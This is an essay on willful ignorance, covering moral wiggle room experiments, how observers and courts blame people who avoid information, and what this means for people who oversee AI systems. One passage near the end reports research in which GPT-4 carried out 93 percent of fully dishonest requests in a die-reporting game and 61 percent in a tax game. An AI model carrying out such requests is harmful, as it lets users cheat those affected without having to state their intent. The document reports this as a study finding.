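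The two results can be combined to estimate how many of those who avoided the information would have been generous had they seen it. Of every 100 participants, 55 are generous when the facts are in front of them. When participants had to click to see the facts, 60 of every 100 looked, and about 62 percent of those, or 37 people, were generous. If these 60 would have acted the same way without having to click, the other 18 generous people must be among the 40 who did not look. So a little under half of the 40 would have been generous had they looked, and the rest would have taken the money regardless. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages from different analyses. It also does not show how many of the 18 wanted an excuse and how many were not paying attention.

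tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, object that Vu and colleagues too readily attribute the avoidance to selfishness. As long as the other player's payoffs stay hidden, the selfish option is the better choice for everyone, including those who overlooked the button. Taking it therefore says little about why a person did not look.

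Their data also weaken the argument based on kinder people looking more often. In one condition, participants divided money between two charities. One option was simply better and the participants' own earnings were not at stake, so nobody needed an excuse. Yet people who scored lower on measures of concern for others, honesty and proneness to guilt were more likely to leave the information hidden. Less caring people may pay less attention to what happens to others. If so, inattention could also explain why the people who choose to look are kinder than average.

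### How much of the avoidance is an excuse

As described earlier, most of the avoidance remained when Exley and Kessler removed the need for an excuse by giving the decider's earnings to someone else. But people with no money at stake might stop paying attention, which would make the need for an excuse look less important than it is. Exley and Kessler therefore also ran a version in which the decider received both players' payoffs. The decider still had no one to be selfish towards, but now had more to gain from the information.

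Even then, 55 percent did not look, only ten points fewer than the 65 percent in the standard game. With the payoffs Exley and Kessler used, someone who chose the better-sounding option without looking would earn 90 cents on average, and someone who looked first would earn $1.05. The participants who did not look thus passed up free information worth 15 cents to them, in a game where the largest possible payment was $1.10.

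These participants were not indifferent to others. When both players' interests agreed and everyone could see the payoffs, 97 percent of deciders picked the option that was better for both. A dislike of hard choices also explained little of the avoidance. In two of the studies, Exley and Kessler changed the payoffs so that helping one person never hurt another and neither situation was worse news than the other. With none of the decider's own money at stake, avoidance fell only from 54 to 44 percent. Much of the remaining avoidance seems to have come from laziness, inattention or confusion.

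tho Pesch and colleagues studied 878 people, each of whom made several decisions over ten days. Sometimes they divided money between themselves and a charity. In other rounds they chose between a fair and an efficient division between two charities, or between two options of which one was clearly better. Each person faced each choice once with everything visible and once with part of it hidden behind a click. They left the information hidden 23 percent of the time when their own money was involved, 20 percent when they had to choose between fairness and efficiency, and 13 percent when one option was clearly better.

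Because the same people made all these decisions, tho Pesch and colleagues could look for individual patterns. People who avoided information only when their own money was involved accounted for 41 percent of the avoidance in that situation. Just over half of this group had been generous with the facts in view and selfish when they could avoid them, as people looking for an excuse would be, and they accounted for 21 percent of the avoidance. Most of the others in the group took the money both times, and may have wanted to spare themselves a bad feeling or had no use for the information. A third of the avoidance came from people who left the information hidden in all three situations, even the one with an obvious right answer.

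Exley and Kessler's method, applied to the same data, would attribute only 9 percent of the avoidance to excuses. Some participants, who were unusually concerned for others, avoided information only when choosing between two charities. Because the method compares overall rates of avoidance, it subtracts these participants from those who avoided information only when they could profit, which makes excuses look less common.

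Another 19 percent of the avoidance came from people who looked when one option was plainly better but avoided both of the harder choices. They may dislike weighing one person's interests against another's. With their control condition, Exley and Kessler rightly do not count this as a concern for one's image, but it can still be willful ignorance. A deployment approver may leave a safety report unread because she dreads weighing a delay against a danger to patients. She may not care about the bonus or how she looks, but she is avoiding a duty the report would bring.

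None of these percentages reliably estimates how common excuses are outside the laboratory. In their study, tho Pesch and colleagues inferred motives from patterns of choice, and the people who dropped out were less conscientious and less concerned for others than those who stayed. But both experiments found some avoidance that fits excuse-seeking and a good deal that doesn't. Grossman and Hua accept that inattention plays a large role, but they also cite Momsen and Ohndorf, who argue that inattention alone cannot explain the results.

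The people whose choices were consistent with seeking an excuse had middling scores for concern about others. This is roughly what the self-image model predicts, since firmly selfish people will choose selfishly without an excuse, and firmly generous people don't want one.

### What makes people look more or less often

The largest changes come from altering what happens if the decider does nothing. Zachary Grossman tested this in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014). When deciders had to click to see the payoffs, as in the original game, 45 percent stayed ignorant. When they had to click either to see the payoffs or to keep them hidden, 25 percent stayed ignorant. When they would see the payoffs unless they clicked to keep them hidden, only 3 percent chose ignorance.

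Grossman found evidence that the effort of clicking alone does not explain the difference. According to the working-paper version of *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, some deciders stated in advance what they would choose in each situation. They could then click to find out which situation applied, after it was too late to change their choices. Most did. Clicking took the same effort as before, but what they learned could no longer oblige them to give up money. This is close to the test for willful ignorance described earlier.

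Grossman concludes that people use ignorance as an excuse when they can remain ignorant by default, but that the excuse no longer works when they have to ask for ignorance. Exley and Kessler found that requiring a choice had a similarly large effect, but that the excuse could not explain all of it. When deciders had to say whether they wanted the information, avoidance fell from 65 to 21 percent in the standard game. It still fell from 45 to 20 percent in a version where their own money was not at stake. Requiring a choice evidently makes some people notice information they had overlooked, as well as making ignorance harder to justify.

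In the insurer's system, as in Grossman's first version, a reviewer who does nothing remains ignorant. If the log opened beside every draft, she would have to close it to stay ignorant. The experiments suggest that few people would do that, but she could also leave the log open without reading it, whereas a payoff of $1 or $5 takes no effort to understand.

The effect of the format is not entirely consistent across experiments. Grossman and Hua report that many participants in Larson and Capra's experiment remained ignorant even though they had to actively choose ignorance. In another recent experiment, presenting the choice about information on one screen and the choice about money on the next substantially reduced ignorance, but Grossman had earlier found almost no difference between a single screen and separate ones. Small changes in wording have also had surprisingly large effects in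 pilot studies.

Prices have more predictable effects. According to Grossman and Hua, people avoid information less when it is cheaper, although some still avoid it even when ignorance costs them money. Time pressure, which reviewers with quotas face every day, increases avoidance.

*Inconvenient truths* (2014), an experiment by Joël van der Weele, varied each player's stakes. The size of the other player's possible benefit made little difference to how many people looked, but more people chose not to look when the fair option cost them more. Similarly, in the self-image model of the hospital approver, a larger bonus makes her more tempted to leave the report unread, as long as her guilt would exceed the bonus. If overseers behave like these players, whether they look may depend more on what they would lose from a bad finding than on how badly the patients would be affected.

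Grossman and Hua cite a 2014 study by Lauren Feiler as evidence that people find ignorance more attractive when the selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone. The simple version of the model predicts the opposite unless people's discomfort at not looking grows quickly as harm becomes more likely, and Feiler's result suggests that it may. If so, an overseer's suspicion that something is wrong would be a weaker sign of willful ignorance than the model implies.

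Whether people avoid information also depends on its content, for which Exley and Kessler cite work by Serra-Garcia and Szech, and on what other people do and expect. Several studies in Grossman and Hua's review found that telling people about norms or others' behavior can reduce avoidance. In one, merely asking participants what they believed about others reduced it dramatically, though it remains unclear why.

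Bringing in an informed third party does not always reduce ignorance. Ivan Soraperra and colleagues created a market in which advisers who knew the consequences competed for deciders' business. Deciders who did not want to know sought out advisers who would keep quiet, and overall ignorance hardly changed. A company that can choose its own auditors may be able to do the same. By contrast, in an experiment by Mol, Soraperra and van der Weele, most third parties followed their own views about whether to pass on the information, though some went along with a decider's wish not to know.

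In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024) told some deciders which political party the other player supported. About two-thirds avoided learning how their choice would affect the other player, whatever that player's politics. But hiding the payoffs hurt players from the decider's own party more, because deciders otherwise treated them better. It increased selfish choices by about 32 percentage points when both players supported the same party, compared with about 21 points when they supported opposing ones.

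In some settings the effect disappears. Grossman and Hua list null results from Norwegian participants, from decisions about donations, and from games in which one player decides whether to repay another's trust. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* (Balafoutas, Sandakov and Zhuravleva, 2021) adds one from a game about bribery. It notes that taking the largest bribe may not seem like a serious violation in some cultures and contexts, and people who see nothing wrong with an action have less need for an excuse. The same could be true in a company where everyone approves drafts unread.

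### From the game to the overseer's job

The sums in these experiments are tiny compared with a launch bonus or a career. Exley and Kessler found much the same overall pattern when they multiplied the payoffs by ten, but even then the decider gave up only $1 by being fair. They attributed 29 and 34 percent of the avoidance to image concerns in the two studies with larger payoffs, and between 14 and 24 percent in the four with smaller ones. They do not draw a conclusion from this, and one of the two larger-payoff studies also differed in using students in a laboratory. Still, the difference is consistent with van der Weele's finding that people avoid information more when being fair costs them more, and it gives some reason to expect excuses to matter more at work than in an online game.

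The participants were mostly students or online workers. Exley and Kessler's online participants all had internet addresses in the United States. Grossman and Hua cite a large cross-cultural study showing that willful ignorance is not confined to one region, but the Norwegian results suggest that its rate may vary from place to place. Professional reviewers may also differ from students in other ways, such as training.

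Most players also faced the choice only once or a few times. The meta-analysis contains about five decisions per participant, while a reviewer might make that many in ten minutes. Repeating the choice could make people more or less likely to look. Participants in the experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues avoided information less often in later rounds, but an overseer who has opened hundreds of clean logs has learned that looking is usually a waste of time.

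Perhaps most importantly, it was not the players' job to look. Spiekermann argues that people have a moral obligation to find out relevant facts when this is easy and could help them act better, but a player who ignored the button broke no rule and let down no employer. An overseer is paid to look, which may make ignorance harder to excuse. The null results in games about trust also suggest this. On the other hand, a player who learned of a conflict only had to choose between a dollar and a clear conscience. An overseer who opens a log may also face extra work, blame for earlier decisions and lawsuits over what they knew, so the game leaves out some of the strongest reasons not to look.

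## How people and courts judge those who chose not to know

In most of the laboratory games, nobody could punish a player for not clicking the button. But an overseer has to answer to superiors, customers and sometimes a court, so the temptation not to look depends partly on whether they accept ignorance as an excuse.

### Punishment in laboratory games

Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, added a third party to modified versions of the moral wiggle room game. The third party saw what the decider had done and what the players earned, and could punish the decider. Third parties punished willfully ignorant deciders less than deciders who knew the consequences and chose the same outcome when that outcome was unfair, but more when it was fair.

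Compared with looking, not looking therefore brought the decider a harsher judgment when nobody got hurt and a milder one when somebody did. At work, an overseer may get the milder judgment with little risk of the harsher one. The third parties in the experiment knew the decider had not looked, whatever the outcome, but an insurer has little reason to check whether its reviewer opened the log for a claim that turned out fine.

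The injured party may be lenient too. In 1956 the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that ignorance could be a strength in bargaining, and *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2013) tested the idea. A proposer chose between two offers, and a responder could accept the chosen offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. One offer always paid the proposer more. Chance determined whether it was the better or worse offer for the responder, who always knew which. When the experimenters kept proposers ignorant of this, the proposers almost always got the offer they preferred. In other versions proposers could choose to stay ignorant, which also tended to benefit them, particularly if the responder couldn't be sure that the ignorance was deliberate. Similarly, a patient cannot tell whether a reviewer left a log unopened to avoid knowing what it contained or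 because they were busy.

Ignorance protected these players only compared with knowing and going ahead anyway. People have little reason to punish a decider who looks and then makes the fair choice. The protection is therefore most useful to an overseer who would have a lot to lose by acting on bad news.

### What people infer from a refusal to look

In *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025) argue that when someone declines to find out, people base blame on what they infer about what the person already suspected, what the person would have done with the facts, and the person's character.

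Much of the evidence comes from Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues (2023), in *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing*. In their first experiment, 201 participants read about chief executives who had to approve or reject a profitable product. One product was a fertilizer containing a little-known enzyme that might kill wildlife. The executive always approved it, and wildlife always died, but the executive's knowledge varied:

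- In the willful ignorance version, a research report mentioned a new study of the enzyme without giving its findings, and the executive decided not to look at the study.
- In the unintentional ignorance version, the report left the study out, so the executive had no idea that it existed.
- In the two remaining versions the executive knew about the harm, either from the report or from looking up the study.

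Participants rated the executive's responsibility from 0 to 10. The regression estimates imply averages of about 6.2 for unintentional ignorance, 7.9 for willful ignorance and 9.4 for knowledge, however the executive had acquired it. Compared with knowledge, willful ignorance therefore reduced the rating a little under half as much as unintentional ignorance did. The willfully ignorant executive's position is close to that of a deployment approver who knows a test report exists and leaves it unread.

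Participants also thought that the willfully ignorant executive had considered the harm more likely. On a similar scale, the estimates imply a rating of about 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the unintentionally ignorant one. This inference is sensible, since people who expect good news have little reason to avoid it. To test how much the inference affected blame, Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which they told 395 participants how likely each ignorant executive thought the harm was. The gap in responsibility between willful and unintentional ignorance shrank from about 1.7 points to 0.9, so the executive's presumed suspicion of harm seems to explain part but not all of the extra blame. Oddly, participants did not hold an executive who put the chance of harm at 50 percent clearly more responsible than one who put it at 20 percent.

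Some of the remaining gap comes from beliefs about what the executive would have done with the facts. Someone who would change their plans after hearing bad news has a reason to find out, so people take avoidance as a sign that the news would have made no difference. Participants thought the willfully ignorant executive would have been more likely to launch the product anyway. When participants in a third experiment were told what the executive would have done, the gap narrowed further.

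This second inference is weaker than the first. In the self-image model, many people avoid the facts because the facts would change what they do, and the meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues suggests that many real players who stayed ignorant would have been generous if they had looked. An observer who assumes that an approver would have launched the system even if she had known the facts may be judging her too harshly.

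People also see avoidance as a sign of bad character. *Why blame the ostrich?* (Kirfel and Hannikainen, 2023) reports two experiments based on a drug-smuggling case in which a courier avoids inspecting a suitcase. According to the 2025 review by Kirfel and colleagues, participants expected a willfully ignorant defendant to steal when given a chance to divide money, and an unsuspecting one to share it fairly. They considered the willfully ignorant defendant more antisocial than the unsuspecting one, but less antisocial than one who knew.

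An innocent reason for not looking weakens these inferences. The same review cites experiments by Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz in which participants blamed willfully ignorant people less when finding out would have been burdensome. They also held ignorant people less responsible if those people had shown that they wanted to know.

### Willful blindness in court

Many criminal statutes apply only to people who act knowingly, but American courts have long held that defendants cannot escape them by deliberately avoiding the truth. In a leading case, *United States v. Jewell* (1976), Jewell had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. There was evidence that he knew of the compartment and had avoided finding out what was in it so that he could deny responsibility if the drugs were discovered. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction,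 reasoning that people who know enough to deliberately avoid the proof of a fact in effect know the fact.

If courts apply this idea loosely, they may punish people who were only careless. In *U.S. v. Giovannetti*, Posner (1990) considered the conviction of Nicholas Janis, a gambler who rented out a small house he owned near Chicago. An illegal gambling business used the house for months to take bets by telephone, and an aide to the head of the business often paid the rent. Another gambler, who knew no more than Janis did, thought bets might be coming from the house. The trial judge told the jury that it could infer knowledge from "a combination of suspicion and indifference to the truth." The appeals court held that the judge should not have given this instruction, because Janis had only failed to ask, and there was no evidence that he had done anything to avoid learning the truth.

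In 2011 the Supreme Court set out a similar requirement in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a dispute over deep fryers. According to the ruling, the Hong Kong company Pentalpha copied a fryer made by the French company SEB. Pentalpha had bought the SEB fryer in Hong Kong, and it had no American patent markings. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and found no infringement. Pentalpha was liable for encouraging others to infringe the patent only if it knew that they were infringing it.

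The Court held that willful blindness could take the place of this knowledge, but only if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Justice Samuel Alito contrasted this with recklessness, in which a person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and with negligence, in which a person should have known of such a risk but didn't. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose, but Pentalpha still lost. Alito could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to prepare "a claim of plausible deniability."

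The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes this decision as the first time the Supreme Court let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and says the standard might extend to all federal crimes requiring knowledge. Several appeals courts have since applied the standard in criminal cases.

Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, as he had in *Jewell* when he was an appeals judge. He argued that willful blindness isn't knowledge, because someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted the traditional view that the willfully blind are as culpable as those who know. For example, a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand may be less culpable than one who knowingly arranges the lie.

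The participants who judged the executives would have agreed with Kennedy on this last point, since they held the willfully ignorant less responsible than those who knew. Some philosophers and legal theorists would equate willful ignorance with knowledge only if the ignorant person would have acted the same way knowing the facts, a condition that the *Global-Tech* test does not include. In *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch defends a restrained version of the doctrine that treats ignorance as knowledge only when the two are equally culpable.

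The doctrine is also mainly Anglo-American. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law notes in *willful ignorance* that it would be needed less in Germany because of the concept of *dolus eventualis*. Roughly, this means that a person who recognizes that harm is possible and accepts it can count as acting intentionally. A German approver who suspected a fault and went ahead might therefore be liable without any finding that she had deliberately avoided learning the facts.

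### Two approvers who avoid a test result

Suppose a law punishes anyone who knowingly puts a dangerous medical AI system into use, and two hospital managers each approve a system with a serious fault. One manager never ordered an evaluation, and the other ordered one but told the evaluators not to write down the results.

A prosecutor would have trouble proving either part of the *Global-Tech* test in the first manager's case. The test requires her to have believed that a fault was highly probable. The approver in the earlier numerical example had good reason to leave the report unread when she put the chance of a fault at 30 percent, a substantial risk that few people would call a high probability. Choosing not to know can therefore be tempting well before the doctrine applies. The missing evaluation might also have been the best evidence of what the manager had reason to believe.

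She also didn't do anything. Like Janis, she failed to ask, and she can give ordinary reasons, such as the cost of testing or the supplier's assurances. Her position is weaker if engineers warned her and she turned down a test they proposed. A footnote in the *Global-Tech* ruling quotes an appeals court that held that ignorance is deliberate if a defendant had notice that a crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate." Alito cited this as one of several versions of the same doctrine, so a documented refusal to investigate might count as a deliberate action. An approver who never raised the subject would still be hard to hold liable.

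The second manager gave an order, and the evaluators can testify about it. The order also suggests that she expected bad results, much as Pentalpha's silence suggested that it expected a patent. The prosecutor would still have to prove that she thought a fault highly probable, and she might say that she didn't want preliminary figures to circulate before anyone had checked them. But she would have to explain something she did, while the first manager has to explain only an omission. If the evaluators told her the results in person, the prosecutor would not need to rely on willful blindness, because she would have actual knowledge. Her order would only have made that knowledge harder to prove.

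An approver acts much as Pentalpha did if she orders an evaluation but withholds from the evaluators the cases in which engineers have seen the system fail. She gets a clean report, as Pentalpha got a favorable letter from its lawyer, and a court may treat the withholding as evidence against her. The doctrine therefore applies more easily to people who interfere with an inquiry than to people who never begin one. An approver who worried only about this doctrine would do best to avoid evaluations altogether, but she could still be liable for negligence or for breaching a legal duty to test.

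### Blame for people who work with AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that observers may assign a person more responsibility for a team's mistake when the teammate is an AI rather than another person. An overseer who points to the AI system may therefore not avoid blame. The four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, described a team that processed bank loans, made up of one person and either an AI system or a second person. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story did not show which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

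In all four studies, participants assigned the person more responsibility, by 7 to about 14 points, when the teammate was an AI rather than another person. In the second study, for instance, observers gave the person about 65 points in a team with an AI and between 51 and 54 in a team with another person. Whether the mistake was falsifying clients' finances or misnumbering files made little difference. When participants in the first study imagined being the employee, they also took more responsibility with an AI teammate (48 points) than with a human one (41), although in both cases they still gave the teammate more than half.

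Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits set by others, and its human colleague as free to question or override it. In the second study, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point difference. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the same participants gave both ratings and may have adjusted one to match the other. The studies also weren't preregistered, and participants judged imaginary cases.

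The stories did not say whether the employee had checked the AI's work, but an overseer's incentive to look depends partly on whether looking reduces blame. If observers blame her more for an error she never looked for than for one she looked for carefully and missed, she can reduce her blame by looking. If they blame her equally in both cases, looking helps her only when it prevents the harm.

People who believe the human was free to intervene are often mistaken. The insurance reviewer whose manager allows her eight seconds for each claim cannot both open every log and meet her quota. Under the framework of Kirfel and colleagues, people are blameworthy for a bad outcome only if they could have averted it by acting differently, and for most claims she could not. Most people would probably accept this excuse, since they blame the ignorant less when finding out is hard. But they would have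 to know about the quota, and a patient whose claim is wrongly refused may see only that a human reviewer approved the refusal.

She isn't blameless, though. She knows that she is approving drafts she hasn't checked, and that others will take her approval to mean someone has. It would be fair to blame her for keeping quiet about this, or for not opening the logs of the few claims that looked wrong, but not for every letter she missed. Even the blame for keeping quiet should be mild if she could lose her job for complaining. If she had asked for more time and been refused, she would be less responsible, and the experiments by Kovacevic and colleagues suggest that people would judge her that way.

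More of the blame belongs to the manager, who had the power to change the quota. Setting a quota is a deliberate action, so it comes closer to meeting the second part of the *Global-Tech* test than anything the reviewer did. A court would still need evidence that the manager thought faults highly probable and set the quota to avoid hearing about them. The manager could reply that the quota was meant to save money.

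Blame depends as much on authority as on time. A monitor who can read alerts but cannot stop the system may be to blame for failing to pass on a warning, but not for failing to shut the system down. A deployment approver who could have ordered a test, waited for the result and refused to launch cannot claim that she lacked time or authority. Yet if she never ordered the test, she is also the overseer to whom the law of willful blindness is hardest to apply.

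## Experiments in which people decide with an AI system

An overseer usually starts from an AI system's answer and can accept it without asking how the system reached it. Players in the original wiggle room game were given no such answer, but researchers have since run several experiments in which people decide with an AI system. In one of them, people could take the system's prediction and decline the reasons for it.

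### Loan officers who could decline an explanation

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, had people act as loan officers for a private American lender. He recruited 2,512 participants online, according to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*. Participants considered pairs of unemployed borrowers who each wanted $10,000 for living expenses. An AI system rated one borrower low risk, with less than a 10 percent chance of default, and the other high risk, with more than a 90 percent chance. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. The borrowers were real, and the answers of randomly selected participants determined which loans the lender approved.

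Chan randomly assigned participants to one of two pay schemes. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the working paper, some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Overriding the AI cost people on the fixed bonus nothing, but people on the repayment bonus had good reason to think it would cost them money, since the AI had predicted that the extra borrower would default.

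Before deciding, participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating, and some could also choose whether to see the rating itself. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the preregistered plan, lists three kinds of explanation. One described only in general terms how a neural network predicts risk. Another also showed how much each financial feature contributed to the high-risk rating, and the third added the contributions of race and gender. Some participants received a hint beforehand that the AI might use financial factors, and others a hint that it might use demographics.

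About 80 percent of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45 percent chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. The repayment bonus made people more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, according to Altiorem. In a condition that drew attention to auditing the AI for fairness, the difference was about 10 points.

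People who were merely tired or bored would have skipped both the prediction and the explanation. But people could have an innocent reason to take the prediction and skip the explanation. Someone who knows that one borrower will almost certainly repay and the other almost certainly won't already knows enough to earn the bonus. Chan tested this by replacing the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. The explanation was still of no use for earning the bonus, but it could no longer reveal discrimination. The difference between the two pay schemes almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan framed the explanation as purely financial. The repayment bonus therefore seems to have led people to avoid explanations because of what they might learn about race and gender.

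This design is close to the test for motive that the insurer could run on its reviewers. Participants were randomly assigned one of two bonuses. The explanation was equally easy to get under both, and only the cost of acting on it differed. The result is good evidence that some people avoid looking into an AI system's decisions because of what they would then feel obliged to do.

Paying for good results does not always discourage people from checking an AI. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022), people solved difficult mazes with an AI's help, for either $0.01 or $0.50 per correct maze. With the larger bonus, they were less likely to accept the AI's answer when it was wrong. Looking carefully at the AI's answer could only help them, whereas in the loan experiment it could give people a reason to do something that paid less.

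Some of Chan's participants did change their decisions when they saw the reasons. Participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to approve both borrowers if the explanation showed that race and gender had contributed to the high-risk rating. Altiorem describes this as an increase of 40.6 percent, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26 percent. The effect remained when Chan controlled for participants' own estimates of future performance, so they apparently overrode the AI because they considered the rating unfair rather than inaccurate.

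The avoidance may have had little effect on lending, since about three-quarters still followed the AI. If the people who avoided the explanation because of the repayment bonus were typical, seeing it would have changed the minds of only 7.4 percent of them, or fewer than one in 100 of all participants. But if they avoided it because it would have changed their decisions, as in the self-image model, the bonus could have altered the decisions of up to seven participants in 100.

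The repayment bonus also explains only a small part of the avoidance. More than half of participants skipped the explanation, including many on the fixed bonus, who had no money to lose. A difference of 8.8 points would account for roughly 15 percent of the avoidance among people on the repayment bonus, near the bottom of the range that Exley and Kessler attributed to image concerns in the wiggle room game. Willful ignorance could account for a larger share, because people on the fixed bonus may also have dreaded weighing fairness against the lender's money.

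Chan also let participants punish others for accepting the AI's recommendation. Cutting another decider's bonus by a dollar cost them only one cent, so the penalties show what they disapproved of, but not how much they would sacrifice to punish it. According to Altiorem, participants took away 13.3 percent of the earnings of deciders who were on the repayment bonus and had accepted biased recommendations. Penalties were 51 percent higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered.

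The meaning of this result depends on whom these people are compared with, which Altiorem does not say. Chan's plan included deciders who knew that the AI took race into account, others who did not know, and others who declined to find out. If the penalties were higher than those for people who simply did not know, the result matches the earlier studies of chief executives. If they were higher than those for people who knew, declining to look made the punishment worse, which would contradict the experiment by Bartling and colleagues.

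### People who don't see what an explanation is for

The second experiment in Chan (2025), *Value of AI Explanations*, removed the question of fairness. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, and a correct prediction improved their chance of a bonus. An AI had labeled the borrower high risk, and the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay for a one-line explanation naming the main reason for the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years in a full-time training program and had not been fired, and they stated a price again. Chan used a procedure in which participants did best by stating what the explanation was really worth to them.

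The free information should have made the explanation more valuable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the label was equally likely to be based on the employment gap or on heavy debts, and that 80 percent of borrowers with this label default in either case. At first the explanation doesn't help, because a participant should predict default whatever the reason and will be right 80 percent of the time.

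Now suppose that borrowers whose label rests on a gap spent in training default only 30 percent of the time. Without the explanation, a participant who knows about the training does best to predict default, and is right 55 percent of the time. With it, she can predict default when the reason is debt and repayment when the reason is the gap. She is then right 80 percent of the time in the first case and 70 percent in the second, for an average of 75 percent. The explanation now raises her accuracy by 20 percentage points, although it did not improve her accuracy before she heard about the training.

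After participants received the free information, the amount they would pay instead fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only among people whom Chan had walked through the two cases in a tutorial. Everyone stated a price without the free information first, so fading interest may explain part of the fall. But the people who had the tutorial answered in the same order, so many of the others had probably failed to see how the two pieces of information fitted together.

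These participants undervalued the explanation when it was most useful, even though they had no guilt to avoid. A reviewer at the insurer might do the same. If she knows that a patient's old diagnosis was wrong, she has a special reason to open the log and check whether the system relied on it, but she may feel that she already knows enough. She isn't trying to stay ignorant, so a few minutes of training might be enough to get her to look.

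This rival account could explain why so many participants in the loan experiment skipped the explanation under both pay schemes. It explains less well why the repayment bonus increased avoidance when race and gender were involved but barely did otherwise. Both causes probably contributed, and the misjudgment may well have been the more common one.

Skipping an explanation can also be sensible. Research with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, reported in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), suggests that people may make worse decisions when they see an AI's explanation than when they see only its recommendation. An explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong. An overseer who ignores the explanation is still looking if she examines the case and forms her own view.

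Most people want to know why an AI made a decision when they have nothing at stake themselves. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, reports an experiment in which 393 people saw an AI choose how a self-driving car would crash. In one version the car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and in the other it could only damage property. An explanation of the AI's choice was free, and 85 percent opened it in the pedestrian version, compared with 88 percent in the property version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People expected the explanation to make them more anxious when it concerned deaths, but this expected anxiety did not measurably reduce their interest in it, while curiosity strongly increased their interest.

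Moral subject matter alone evidently doesn't make people avoid an AI's explanation. Nothing these participants read could have required them to give anything up. They also had to wait a minute and a half whether or not they opened the explanation, so reading it gave them something to do. A busy reviewer wouldn't have that reason to open it. In a follow-up with 492 people, those who wanted to defend their existing views were less likely to open the explanation, and there were signs that this tendency was stronger when the AI had decided differently from them. An overseer who has already made up her mind might therefore avoid an explanation even if she has no bonus to protect.

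### Instructions that leave the method to the AI

A person can also stay ignorant by not deciding in advance what an AI system should do. A manager at the insurer could tell the system to reduce the cost of claims and never ask which claims it would refuse.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied such instructions with a simple test of honesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning one cent for a reported one and up to six cents for a reported six. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways:

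- They wrote a rule stating which number to report for each possible roll.
- They chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from, which were honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest.
- They set a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit."

About 95 percent of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The share fell to about 75 percent with rules, 50 percent with examples and 15 percent with the dial. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to use the machine, gave almost the same results among those who used it. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions make dishonesty easier to live with, because people can profit from it without having to spell it out.

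The methods also differ in how often a random choice would count as honest, which is one time in seven with the dial and one time in three with the sets of examples. Random choices can't explain the whole result, since far more people chose the most dishonest setting than chance would produce, but the experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of vagueness.

People who gave instructions in ordinary language, as most users of AI now do, behaved more like those who wrote rules. About a quarter asked for some cheating. They asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. In a similar experiment about reporting taxable income, however, participants asked for slightly more from machines.

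The larger difference was in how often human assistants and AI models carried out dishonest requests. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human assistants carried out 42 percent of fully dishonest requests in the die game, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4. In the tax game, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. GPT-4 and the other models in the study are now several generations old, so newer models may behave differently. Still, a machine that complies lets the person giving the instruction stay vague about what they wanted, which is hard to do when a human assistant refuses.

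If people cheat with the dial because they can avoid thinking about what it does, showing them what it does should reduce the cheating. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested this with 788 people in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*. Everyone used the dial, but some also had a table showing what the machine would report at each setting. Separately, some saw the ends of the dial labeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of accuracy and profit.

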